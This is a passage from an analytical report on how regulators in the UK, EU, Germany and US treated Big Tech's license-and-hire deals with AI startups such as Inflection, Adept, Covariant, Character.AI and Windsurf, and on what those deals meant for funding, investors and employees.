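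The CMA also relied on how quickly AI models go out of date. A model loses its value unless people who understand it keep improving it, so the development team is the core of such a business. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have been an enterprise even without other assets, and that the licence strengthened the case. The transition agreement also supports this conclusion, since the remaining company needed help from its former staff.

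Microsoft's strongest argument was that firms must be free to recruit from each other, and the decision does not restrict ordinary recruitment. But this deal is hard to describe as ordinary recruitment because, under the waiver, Microsoft was paying Inflection and its shareholders not to object to losing nearly all of its staff.

### How ChatGPT brought the deal within UK law

Once an enterprise has been found, the deal must also meet a test of size. Inflection earned too little in the UK to meet the turnover test, which left the share of supply test. A deal meets that test if the two businesses supply the same kind of product, they together account for at least 25 per cent of its supply in the UK, and the deal increases that share.

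The CMA calculated shares from UK web visits to a selection of 14 chatbots in February 2024. Pi and Copilot each had between 0 and 5 per cent, so their combined share was at most 10 per cent. ChatGPT had between 60 and 70 per cent, and the CMA counted this share as Microsoft's because it considered that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave Microsoft "material influence" over OpenAI. On this measure, the CMA could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection only because of Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI.

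Microsoft also objected that the people it had hired brought no share of supply with them, since Pi and its users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA answered that visits to Pi just before the deal were the best available guide to the strength of the business that had moved to Microsoft. This follows from the CMA's view that the team was the core of the business, but it counts visitors to a website Microsoft had not acquired toward Microsoft's share.

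The CMA later examined the OpenAI partnership itself and decided in March 2025 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). That does not necessarily undermine the Inflection decision. According to *Open and shut*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, UK law recognises several levels of control, including material influence, and a merger requires somebody to acquire control they did not have before. Influence dating from 2019 can therefore count towards Microsoft's share of chatbots without making the partnership a new merger.

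### Why the CMA cleared the deal

A competition authority judges a deal's effect by comparing it with the counterfactual, which is what would probably have happened without the deal. The CMA assumed that Inflection would have continued to compete much as it had before March 2024. It noted that nobody had asked it to use a different assumption and that it had no other evidence for one.

The failing-firm defence is relevant to the funding explanation because Microsoft could have used it if Inflection had been close to running out of money. The CMA's statement implies that Microsoft did not. This does not prove that Inflection was financially healthy, because Microsoft could more easily argue that Inflection had never been much of a rival.

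The CMA agreed with that argument. At this first stage it only had to decide whether there was a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition, and did not need to show that Inflection's future products would have succeeded. Even by this low standard, it found no concern in consumer chatbots or the underlying models.

For chatbots, it relied on three kinds of evidence:

- **Usage.** Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots by UK visits and was much smaller than the ninth. Its share was not growing.
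- **Microsoft's internal documents.** They regularly tracked other competitors but rarely mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no sign that Microsoft was responding to Inflection's plans.
- **Competitors' answers.** Several rivals did not know Inflection well enough to assess it. Others said that emotional intelligence was one feature among many, or that other chatbots had it too.

Inflection's enterprise business was at an early stage, so the CMA had less to examine. None of the potential customers the CMA contacted identified a feature that made Inflection's model more attractive than established suppliers' models.

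The CMA's analysis is weakest on Inflection's future prospects. The CMA accepted that Inflection had a talented team and that Microsoft's documents often praised its founders. But competitors offered no evidence on whether Pi could have improved, and the CMA removed from the published decision most of what Inflection and its founders said about their plans. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the basis for the finding that Inflection would have stayed small, although they can check the finding that it was small.

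The team could be worth $650 million to Microsoft and still have had poor prospects on its own, because Microsoft could give it things it had lacked at Inflection, including a large existing user base and money that did not depend on the next funding round. It is therefore consistent to treat the team as valuable enough to be an enterprise but too weak to matter as a competitor.

### The European Commission runs out of referrals

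The deal was too small for automatic review by the European Commission, and no member state had received a notification. The European Commission (2024) still regarded it as a "concentration", the EU's term for a merger. It reasoned that Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and that Inflection had announced a move into a different business. The Commission thus gave weight to Inflection leaving its earlier business, whereas the CMA had stressed the work the team continued at Microsoft.

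In July 2024, the Commission invited member states to refer the deal to it, and seven did so. On 3 September, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that a country cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the matter on 18 September without deciding whether the deal harmed competition.

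The Dutch request, one of the seven, may well have led to a serious investigation. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, the Dutch competition authority (ACM) explains that it feared the loss of an innovative new chatbot company. It describes Pi as a success whose user base had grown substantially in a short time, a more favourable view than the CMA's. The ACM never had the chance to test this view, and its chairman said it remained to be seen whether the deal would harm Dutch consumers. The authority used the case to ask for a call-in power, which would also let it refer such deals to the Commission.

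### Germany finds a merger but too few users

The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then considered whether it could act alone. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft/Inflection* (2025) notes that until recently the authority had not thought merger law allowed it to review the direct hiring of a company's key staff. It took the opposite view in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), published on 29 November. After examining Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders, it concluded that the hiring and the licence terms together amounted to a de facto takeover.

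Germany has a threshold designed for startups with little revenue. A deal can qualify for merger review if the buyer pays more than €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. Microsoft's payment was large enough, but the Bundeskartellamt decided that Pi had too few German users, so it closed the case without assessing the effect on competition.

| Authority | Was it a merger? | Could it review the deal? | Finding on competition |
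|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | Yes | Yes, through the share of supply test | No realistic prospect of harm |
| European Commission | Yes | No, after the referrals were withdrawn | None |
| Bundeskartellamt | Yes | No, too little business in Germany | None |

In the United States, the deal did not trigger an automatic review because Microsoft had not formally bought Inflection's assets. The Federal Trade Commission was already inquiring into Microsoft's AI investments when the deal became public but, unlike European regulators, it published no finding on Inflection in 2024.

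### How far the British finding reaches

A large firm can no longer assume that individual contracts, a non-exclusive licence and the startup's survival will lead the UK to treat a license-and-hire deal as recruitment. Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* (2024) emphasises how much weight the CMA gave to the transfer of the core team together with access to the technology. The law firm notes that, by contrast, the CMA found that Microsoft's agreements with the French developer Mistral did not make Mistral dependent enough for Microsoft to influence its policy.

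The CMA did not say how much of a team has to move. It said that the "vast majority" of Inflection's team had left, and redacted the exact number. A deal for ten researchers out of a hundred would raise a different question, especially if the startup could carry on its main work without them. The CMA also said that a team alone can be an enterprise, which went further than this case required because Microsoft had taken a licence as well. Because the CMA cleared the deal, Microsoft had little reason to challenge the reasoning in court.

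The size tests may limit the reach of the finding more than the definition of an enterprise does. A startup that has not yet released a product has no users or sales to count, even if its researchers are among the best in the field. Pi, by contrast, had at least some British visitors, and Microsoft had its link with ChatGPT. A buyer with a small share of the relevant market might fall outside the test, although the CMA has wide discretion over how to define and measure that share.

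In Europe, laws other than merger control could also apply. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog points to the EU Court of Justice's *Towercast* judgment, which allows authorities to use the ban on abusing a dominant position against some takeovers below the merger thresholds. An authority would first have to show that the buyer was dominant, which for chatbots in 2024 would have meant deciding again how far ChatGPT belonged to Microsoft.

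## Amazon, Adept and Covariant, 2024

In the summer of 2024, Amazon made two license-and-hire deals similar to Microsoft's with Inflection. At the end of June it hired the founders of Adept, which was building AI agents for businesses. Two months later it hired three founders of Covariant, which made software for warehouse robots. Adept publicly gave fundraising as a reason for changing course, which makes it the more relevant case for the funding explanation. A whistleblower accused Amazon of disguising an acquisition of Covariant, so that case is more relevant to how the deals were structured.

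### An agent company with $415 million and few customers

David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, started Adept in 2022 with several colleagues, including Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who at Google had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. Adept planned to train an agent, a model that could carry out tasks in ordinary business software. An employee might ask it to copy figures from documents into a spreadsheet, analyse them and prepare slides on the results.

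Adept raised money easily at first. In *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*, Motamedi (2022) announced a $65 million Series A led by the venture firms Greylock and Addition. Adept raised another $350 million in its Series B in March 2023 (*Announcing our Series B*, 2023), 14 times the median Series B that Carta reports for 2026. Investors reportedly valued the company at $1 billion or more, even though Vaswani and Parmar, two of its best-known founders, had already left to found a competitor, Essential AI.

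Adept's product did not keep up with its funding. According to Garfinkle and Goldman (2024), in *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say*, Adept released an impressive demonstration in 2022 but struggled to win major customers. Hu, Bensinger and Godoy, in *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says*, report that the company published some open-source models but launched no successful commercial product.

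The cost of competing had risen. At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2024, all the money Adept had raised would have lasted less than three months. Adept did not need to match that spending to sell an agent for office work, but it also planned to develop general intelligence, which would have put it in direct competition with the largest developers.

The Information reported that by the spring of 2024 Adept's leaders had discussed a sale or a strategic partnership with large technology companies, including Meta, although a purchase by Meta was unlikely. In mid-June, Garfinkle and Goldman reported talks with Microsoft, which already owned shares in Adept. Two of their sources said that Adept had signed a term sheet, a document setting out the main terms of a proposed deal, and that the deal was not a standard acquisition. Microsoft replied that it had "zero intent to purchase the company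 in whole or in part", which did not rule out a license-and-hire deal. Less than two weeks later, Adept's founders joined Amazon.

### What Adept said about fundraising

Adept explained its decision in a blog post quoted in GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. It wrote that continuing to build both general intelligence and a business product "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers build products on. Adept said it would now concentrate on agent products and run them partly on the models it already had.

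Adept referred to money more directly than anyone did in the Inflection case, but it wrote that raising the money would have distracted it from the product, not that investors had turned it down. A company can say this whether investors are eager, are hesitant or have already refused. The explanation also leaves out the months of talks with possible partners, which must have taken up the founders' attention too.

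Adept had reasons to choose such mild wording. The remaining business still needed customers and partners, who might have avoided a company that investors had rejected. Adept also had some reason to mention fundraising at all. If the cost of models had forced it to abandon its original plan, the founders' departure looked less like a choice, and Amazon could more easily argue that the deal had not removed a serious competitor. By then, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, was asking whether Microsoft had used the Inflection deal to avoid merger reporting.

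Independent reporting supports the statement in part. Albergotti (2024), in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, writes that the rising cost of training models weighed on Adept's plans, and The Information described the search for a partner as a sign of the same pressure. PYMNTS's *AI Firms Seek Big Tech Rescues as Enthusiasm Wanes*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, goes further and describes such deals as rescues of struggling startups that lacked the cash for large models. These accounts cover costs and talks with buyers, but none describes a funding round that Adept tried and failed to complete, or says how much cash it had left.

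TechCrunch's *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire* later quoted Luan as saying that it was "perfectly rational" for companies like Amazon to gather a critical mass of "both talent and compute". This is compatible with the blog post, because Adept would have spent much of any new funding on compute, or computing power. But it suggests that Luan was comparing Adept's prospects with what he could do at Amazon, and he might have preferred Amazon even if Adept could have raised another few hundred million dollars.

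The evidence therefore supports the claim that Adept had too little money for one expensive plan, and too few customers to persuade investors easily that the plan would be profitable. It does not establish that Adept ran out of money. A smaller company selling agents might still have found funding, and Adept's remaining staff set out to build such a company.

### Where Amazon's money went

Amazon agreed to pay a fee for a non-exclusive licence but declined to disclose the terms, according to The Star's *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). Albergotti's sources said that investors would roughly recover the $414 million they had put into Adept, and that the company would receive about $25 million. Amazon probably paid no more than the total of $439 million, since some of the repayment may have come from cash that Adept had not yet spent.

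Albergotti notes that the investors were unhappy to get only their money back but unlikely to complain, because investors known for complaining can lose future deals. They would have received roughly the same amount in an ordinary sale. If Amazon had bought Adept for $439 million and the investors had held the usual 1x liquidation preference, they would have taken $414 million and left $25 million for the founders and employees. In the actual deal, that $25 million went to the company.

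Albergotti suggests that Amazon could have hired Adept's best people by offering them large bonuses, without repaying the investors, but that founders who may want to start another company cannot risk abandoning the investors who backed the last one. Luan oversaw the arrangements for repaying Adept's investors. On this account, Amazon paid the licence fee partly so that the founders could leave on good terms.

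Amazon did, however, plan to use Adept's technology. Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks), told staff in a memo that the company was licensing Adept's agent technology, its models and a few datasets. He expected them to speed up Amazon's own work on agents. Amazon also said it did not regard the deal as an acquisition because it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology. The two statements are compatible because a firm can use technology without owning it, but the memo makes it harder to argue that Amazon wanted only Adept's staff.

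Reports differ on how much of Adept's team moved to Amazon. GeekWire counted around 100 Adept employees on LinkedIn, and Amazon said about 20 would stay, which would mean four-fifths left. Albergotti reported that Adept kept about a third of its staff. A later GeekWire article said a third had joined Amazon. LinkedIn counts can include people who have already left. If Adept had about 60 employees, the first two accounts agree and about 40 people left, which fits later reports that Amazon hired several dozen. GeekWire's later article may have confused the share that joined Amazon with the share that stayed.

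### Questions from Washington

In July 2024, Hu and colleagues reported that the FTC had asked Amazon for more details of the deal. The inquiry was informal and need not lead to a formal investigation. Amazon, Adept and the FTC declined to comment. Albergotti confirmed that the agency had sent Amazon a list of questions. O'Brien and Parvini of the Associated Press report that Senator Ron Wyden also urged the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate. He argued that large technology companies were avoiding formal acquisitions to escape antitrust scrutiny, and would keep doing so until the FTC looked seriously at such deals.

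In 2023 the FTC warned that skilled AI engineers were scarce and that powerful companies might lock them in to weaken rivals. It also said that talented people should be able to move freely between employers. Amazon could defend the Adept deal by citing the FTC's support for free movement, while critics could cite its warning about lock-in. No enforcement action over the deal is known to have followed.

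### Covariant and its warehouse customers

Pieter Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley, founded Covariant in 2017 with Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang. Its software controlled robot arms that pick and sort goods in warehouses. Its customers included the German retailer Otto Group, the medical supplier McKesson and Radial, which handles orders for online shops.

Covariant last raised money in April 2023, 16 months before the deal. GeekWire's *Amazon hires Covariant founders, inks licensing deal with robotics AI startup* reports that it raised $75 million at a valuation of $625 million, bringing its total funding to $222 million. Bloomberg Law's *Robot Software Maker Covariant Gets Takeover Inquiry From Amazon* (2024) gives the total as $245 million. Covariant had recently launched a large robotics model and, on the usual timetable, was due to raise money again within months. It may have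 been under pressure, but neither article reports that it was short of cash or had failed to find investors.

At the start of August, Bloomberg Law reported that Amazon had recently shown interest in a takeover. At the end of the month, Amazon announced a license-and-hire deal. It took a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's models and hired Abbeel, Chen, Duan and about a quarter of the staff, or some 40 people. Zhang stayed, and the chief operating officer, Ted Stinson, became chief executive. Amazon had entered warehouse robotics in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems outright. The whistleblower's complaint concerns why Amazon structured the Covariant deal differently.

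### The whistleblower's complaint

In January 2025, the *Washington Post* reported on a whistleblower's complaint to the FTC, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The whistleblower alleged that Amazon had in effect bought Covariant and disguised the purchase to avoid a merger review. The table separates what the companies had announced from what the whistleblower added.

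| Subject | Announced in 2024 | Alleged in the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Undisclosed | $380 million, plus $20 million a year after closing |
| Licence | Non-exclusive | Limits on Covariant's other sales and licences, with penalties payable to Amazon |
| Covariant's future | Independent, under a new chief executive | A "zombie" company that existed on paper to collect the last payment |
| Reason for the form | Access to models and staff | Avoiding a review that might have blocked a purchase |

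The limits on licensing are the most serious of these allegations. Otto Group competes with Amazon in online retail, and Radial serves other retailers that do. If Covariant had to pay Amazon a penalty for certain sales, Amazon's competitors could have lost a supplier even though Amazon never bought Covariant.

Amazon answered that the licence was non-exclusive and left Covariant free to pursue other deals, according to Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2025). *Whistleblower alleges Amazon's AI licensing deal violated antitrust laws*, another summary of the *Post*'s reporting, adds that the deal was meant to improve Covariant's technology without limiting its ability to compete. But a licence can be labelled non-exclusive even if the contract makes it expensive to grant a second one, so the dispute depends on the exact terms.

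The whistleblower also pointed out that $380 million was far above $119.5 million, the main US reporting threshold at the time. The price alone does not prove that Amazon broke the law, since Amazon could argue that it had bought neither shares nor assets. Restrictions on other licences would weaken that argument, because a technology that only one firm can use freely looks more like an asset it has bought. The HSR Act also prohibits arranging a deal to avoid reporting it, which makes Amazon's motive relevant.

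*Inside AI #4*, a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, summarises an allegation that Covariant's chief executive was recorded saying Amazon chose this structure because a direct acquisition "would have had a transaction blocked". If the recording is accurate, it shows what the chief executive believed about Amazon's reasons, but Amazon's internal documents would be better evidence.

The alleged price of $380 million only partly fits the funding explanation. It was about 61 per cent of Covariant's last valuation, and a startup with strong alternatives might have held out for more. But a discount would be natural, because Amazon was hiring only a quarter of the staff and, at least formally, leaving the business behind. The price also exceeded the total investors had put in, yet reporting on the deal describes large payments to the founders and very little for investors and ordinary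 employees. Both can be true only if much of the money stayed in the company or went to the founders, and no public breakdown shows where it went.

The FTC confirmed that it was reviewing the complaint and declined to comment further. The review is not known to have led to any finding against Amazon, so the claims about the contract remain allegations.

### Amazon's two teams by 2026

In December 2024, Amazon built a new AGI laboratory in San Francisco around the people it had hired from Adept, with Luan in charge. The team grew to about 80 and produced Nova Act, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Prasad left Amazon at the end of 2025, and Luan followed in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*. In July, Amazon closed the site as part of wider job cuts. GeekWire reports that more than a dozen of the Adept recruits had already left and that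 customers could still use Nova Act.

The Adept team no longer had to raise venture money at Amazon, but Amazon still closed its laboratory after about 18 months. Amazon's priorities may explain the closure better than the quality of the team's work does. Even so, the closure is a reason to doubt that funding was the only obstacle to Adept's original plan.

Covariant's founders joined Amazon's warehouse robotics division in 2024, but by July 2026 one of them, Abbeel, was leading Amazon's research on its most advanced general-purpose models. Citing Bloomberg, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure* that Amazon had reduced support for most of its existing Nova models to a minimum and was moving staff and computing power to Abbeel's project. A competition authority reviewing the deal in 2024 would probably have looked at warehouse robots, and might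 have missed the market in which the team mattered most two years later.

Much less is known about the startups themselves. Adept had planned to continue with about 20 people under Zach Brock, its former head of engineering, but there is little public evidence of what they built. Covariant no longer publishes updates on its website. This fits the whistleblower's description of a company that existed only on paper, but a small supplier could also serve its existing customers without publishing updates.

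## Google, Character.AI and Windsurf, 2024 and 2025

Google made two license-and-hire deals much larger than Microsoft's or Amazon's. It paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence and staff from Character.AI, a chatbot company, in August 2024, and a reported $2.4 billion for the same from Windsurf, which made a coding assistant, in July 2025. Character.AI had spent months trying to raise money and was losing a lot of money on its service, whereas Windsurf had agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion. Google used the same form of deal for both, so a startup's shortage of funds cannot be the only reason for choosing it.

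### A popular chatbot that cost too much to run

Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer at Google, left in 2021 with his colleague Daniel De Freitas to start Character.AI. Its users chat with fictional or imitated characters, most of them made by other users. According to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, the company had no revenue in March 2023, when its valuation passed $1 billion. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the $150 million funding round at that valuation.

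*Google takes another startup out of the AI race*, an article from The Verge, put Character.AI's traffic in August 2024 at about a fifth of Google Search's query volume. In October 2026 the service still had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a court filing cited in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Every reply uses computing power, so serving someone who chats for two hours costs far more than serving someone who asks a search engine a few questions.

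Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its subscription revenue never exceeded $2.8 million a month, according to a bankruptcy court declaration by its last chief executive, Colin Adams. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures from the news site 404 Media. Computing costs therefore exceeded subscription revenue by at least $11 million a month, before salaries. At that rate, $150 million would have lasted less than 14 months, though the company probably spent less in 2023.

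Training models accounted for only part of Character.AI's costs. After the Google deal, the company stopped building its own foundation models and adapted open ones, such as Meta's Llama. Its monthly computing bill fell to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026, but its total revenue, including advertising, peaked at $5.3 million a month. Character.AI could not cover the cost of serving its existing users, whereas Adept had lacked money for an ambitious research plan.

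### Stalled talks and a high price

Character.AI's executives discussed raising more money four months after the $150 million round, according to The Information. SiliconANGLE's *Google rehires founders of consumer chatbot startup Character.AI* (2024) reports that by September 2023 they were in talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of more than $5 billion. The company never completed such a round. By August 2024, talks with investors had been stalling for months, and the company had also held informal talks with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and with Elon Musk.

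No comparable account of a stalled round exists for Inflection, Adept or Covariant, so the evidence that funding problems led to the deal is stronger for Character.AI than for those companies. Even so, investors who refused to invest at a $5 billion valuation might have accepted the previous valuation of $1 billion. They would then have had to cover the monthly losses while Character.AI's position weakened. Free open models had reduced the value of building its own, and in the week of the Google deal Meta began letting Instagram users make their own chatbots.

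Shazeer may not have wanted to continue in any case. People who knew him told The Verge that he cared about building artificial general intelligence and had never really been interested in a consumer business. But a week before the deal, he and his team were still interviewing candidates for chief operating officer and chief product officer, which suggests that they had not yet decided to leave.

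Google's terms valued Character.AI at $2.5 billion. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Founders Rejoin Google in Major Licensing Deal Amid AI Antitrust Concerns* (2024) compares this with the $1 billion valuation in its last funding round and the $5 billion once under discussion. If Character.AI's only alternative had been to run out of money, Google could have offered much less. But Google had a reason to pay more: it wanted Shazeer back. TipRanks, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that this was the main purpose of the deal and that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from it. Interest from Meta and Musk may also have strengthened Character.AI's bargaining position.

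The best explanation for Character.AI's willingness to make a deal is therefore that it lacked funds and its service was expensive to run. The price instead reflects how much Google valued one researcher and his team.

### How the fee bought out the shareholders

Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's existing language models and no shares. Character.AI used Google's money to buy out its investors and distributed ownership among its employees, according to Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, which summarises a *Financial Times* interview with Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive. The investors could therefore cash out as they would in a sale, while Google could truthfully say it owned no part of the company.

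*Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* gives the price as $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last round. Investors who put in $150 million in March 2023 would have received about $375 million after 17 months. At that price, liquidation preferences would not have reduced what employees received for their shares.

Startup employees usually earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting. The Verge reported that Character.AI's employees received cash for their vested shares at the $2.5 billion valuation, and would receive the same price for the rest of their existing grants as those vested. An employee with 1,000 shares, 600 of them vested, would have received $52,800 at first and another $35,200 as the remaining shares vested. These terms were generous because a company that loses its founders would normally be worth less, and so would its unvested shares.

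About 30 researchers who built Character.AI's models moved to Google with the founders, while the employees who ran the product stayed. Reports of the company's size differ, but all imply that more than three-quarters of the staff remained. Microsoft, by contrast, hired nearly everyone at Inflection.

The reported total of $2.7 billion exceeds the $2.5 billion valuation by $200 million. The difference may be cash that stayed in the company or pay for the recruits. If Character.AI kept all $200 million, it could have paid for about 20 months of computing at the 2025 rate without using any revenue.

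### From licence money to bankruptcy

Character.AI announced that it would spend more on refining models and developing new features for its users, according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. Shazeer said the licence money and the remaining team put the company in a good position. The Verge's sources expected the company to fail without its founders and researchers.

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using Character.AI's chatbots. Other families brought similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that the companies had agreed to settle. The bankruptcy papers list legal costs among the causes of the failure, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the business would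 have been unsustainable even without those costs.

Character.AI introduced advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and it cut staff. Many employees resigned because they doubted it would survive. Siegler (2026) notes in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* that Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, in September 2026, and that he took much of his technical team with him. This was the second time in just over two years that the startup had lost its leader and part of its technical staff to a large company.

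Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month and owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. On 2 December it announced the results of a court-supervised auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs, a company that a New York venture fund had set up for the purchase, won the chatbot service, the brand and the models with a bid of just over $32 million. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash and that a court would consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

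The two bids include $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts, so the stake that employees received in 2024 is probably worthless. Employees whose shares had vested by then did receive cash from the Google deal. If Character.AI itself owed the later payments on unvested shares, the bankruptcy would also put any unpaid ones at risk.

Disney and Google both obtained non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology, but Disney paid less than 1 per cent of what Google had paid. The prices are not directly comparable, because the licences covered different material and models lose value quickly. Still, the difference supports the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that Google was paying mainly for people. Shazeer, the most important of them, stayed less than two years before leaving for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

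Siegler blames Google for gutting the company but accepts that some of the safety problems began before the deal. The company was also losing money before then. Without the deal, Character.AI would have needed a new investor within months, or deep cuts, and it might have failed sooner. If it had kept Shazeer's team, it might instead have built cheaper models or attracted another buyer for the whole business. The bankruptcy shows that the company could not survive as Google left it, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would have done with its founders.

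### The Justice Department's inquiry

In May 2025, Sisco (2025) reported in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* that Justice Department officials had told Google they were examining whether it had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid formal merger review. The civil inquiry was at an early stage, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing. Google said that it was happy to answer regulators' questions, that it had no ownership stake in Character.AI and that the startup remained a separate company.

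Google's reply addresses the form of the deal, but the department can examine whether a deal harms competition even if the parties did not have to report it. Character.AI's use of money from the deal to buy out its investors, as if Google had bought the company, is also relevant to the deal's form, because a company that sells an ordinary licence keeps the income to run its business.

Federal courts had recently ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in online search and advertising technology. In the search case, the department was asking the judge to let enforcers examine any AI acquisition by Google, regardless of size. This made Google easier to challenge than most buyers, although a monopoly in search does not by itself show that a chatbot deal harmed competition.

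By early December 2026, neither a lawsuit over the deal nor a decision to close the inquiry had become public. The department's office that supervises bankruptcy cases did ask for users' chats to be protected, but that request was separate from the inquiry. Even if a court ruled against Google, it could now restore little, because Shazeer works for OpenAI and the startup is being sold. Google could cite the bankruptcy as evidence that Character.AI had never been a viable competitor. The department could answer that the company failed after Google had hired its research team.

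### Windsurf between OpenAI and Google

Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen, former MIT classmates, founded Windsurf in 2021 and originally called it Codeium. Its coding assistant competed with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and with Cursor, made by the startup Anysphere. When Cognition, another coding startup, bought the remaining business in July 2025, it said Windsurf had $82 million in annual recurring revenue.

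The table uses the dates in Garfinkle (2025), in *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*, and in *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | TechCrunch reports that the company is raising money at a $2.85 billion valuation |
| April | Codeium changes its name to Windsurf |
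| Early May | Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion |
| 11 July | OpenAI confirms that its exclusivity period has expired, and Google announces its deal |
| 14 July | Cognition agrees to buy the rest of Windsurf |

Windsurf could not pursue a deal with another buyer during the exclusivity period. On the day Bloomberg reported OpenAI's $3 billion offer, Mohan promised a big announcement for the next day, but none came. The purchase failed partly because Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot, would have gained access to Windsurf's intellectual property through its partnership with OpenAI.

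Google announced its deal as soon as Windsurf was free to negotiate. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reports that Google hired Mohan, Chen and a small group of employees for its DeepMind laboratory and took no stake in the company. Google paid four-fifths of OpenAI's price and received the team and a non-exclusive licence, but not the product, the customers or most of the staff. Three US senators later named the deal in a letter asking the antitrust agencies to investigate such transactions.

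Windsurf does not appear to have been short of money. Investors were reportedly discussing a valuation close to OpenAI's offer, and funding was plentiful for coding startups. Anysphere, for example, had recently raised $900 million at a valuation of $9 billion. It had also turned down an approach from OpenAI because it did not want to sell.

Windsurf's willingness to sell in May is harder to explain. OpenAI's price was only about 5 per cent above the valuation reported in February, a small premium for giving up the chance of further growth. The founders may have doubted that they could keep up with Cursor, or the funding round may have been less certain than the report implied. Profitability may also have been a concern, because a coding assistant has to pay for computing each time a customer uses it and can grow fast without making a profit. Competition between OpenAI and Google for the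 same team best explains the deal with Google two months later.

That competition may also explain why Google hired the team instead of buying the company. A full purchase at this price would have required notification and a waiting period, during which other companies could have approached Windsurf's engineers. By hiring the team directly, Google could put them to work almost at once. This motive is hard to separate from a wish to avoid merger review, since the deal was quicker partly because it avoided the review.

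### Two deals between Friday and Monday

Google's deal left Windsurf's other employees without their chief executive and most senior researchers, and with shares or options in a company Google had not bought. Storyboard18's *Google bolsters AI with $2.4 billion deal to hire Windsurf team*, citing CNBC, reports that the $2.4 billion covered licence fees and pay for the recruits. TechCrunch later reported that about half went to investors and half to pay packages for some 40 people, including the founders.

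The following weekend, Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand and customer contracts. It announced that all remaining employees would share in the proceeds, and it waived the minimum period that new recruits had to work before any of their shares vested. Google's deal had not guaranteed these employees a buyer. They received money for their shares because Cognition chose to buy the business and include them.

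Cognition bought Windsurf three days after the Google deal and kept the product going. The employees it took on were paid for their shares, but about three weeks later Cognition laid off 30 of them and offered the other 200 or so money to leave.

| Group | Character.AI | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Jobs at Google, and hundreds of millions of dollars for Shazeer | Jobs and pay packages at Google |
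| Investors | About 2.5 times the last share price | About half of Google's $2.4 billion |
| Other recruits | Jobs at Google, and cash for vested shares | Jobs and pay packages at Google |
| Staff left behind | Cash for vested shares, later payments on existing grants, and ownership of the company | A share of the proceeds from Cognition |

### Why a licence fee may not reach employees

In a sale, the buyer has to pay for employees' vested shares. A licence fee goes to the company instead, and employees receive cash only if the directors distribute some of it. The directors may have good reason to keep the money, since the company still has to pay wages and bills.

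Unvested shares are even less secure. Some employment contracts speed up vesting when the company is sold, but a licence and a series of resignations may not count as a sale. The remaining employees then keep earning shares in a company that has lost the people who made it valuable. If they resign too, they usually give up whatever has not yet vested.

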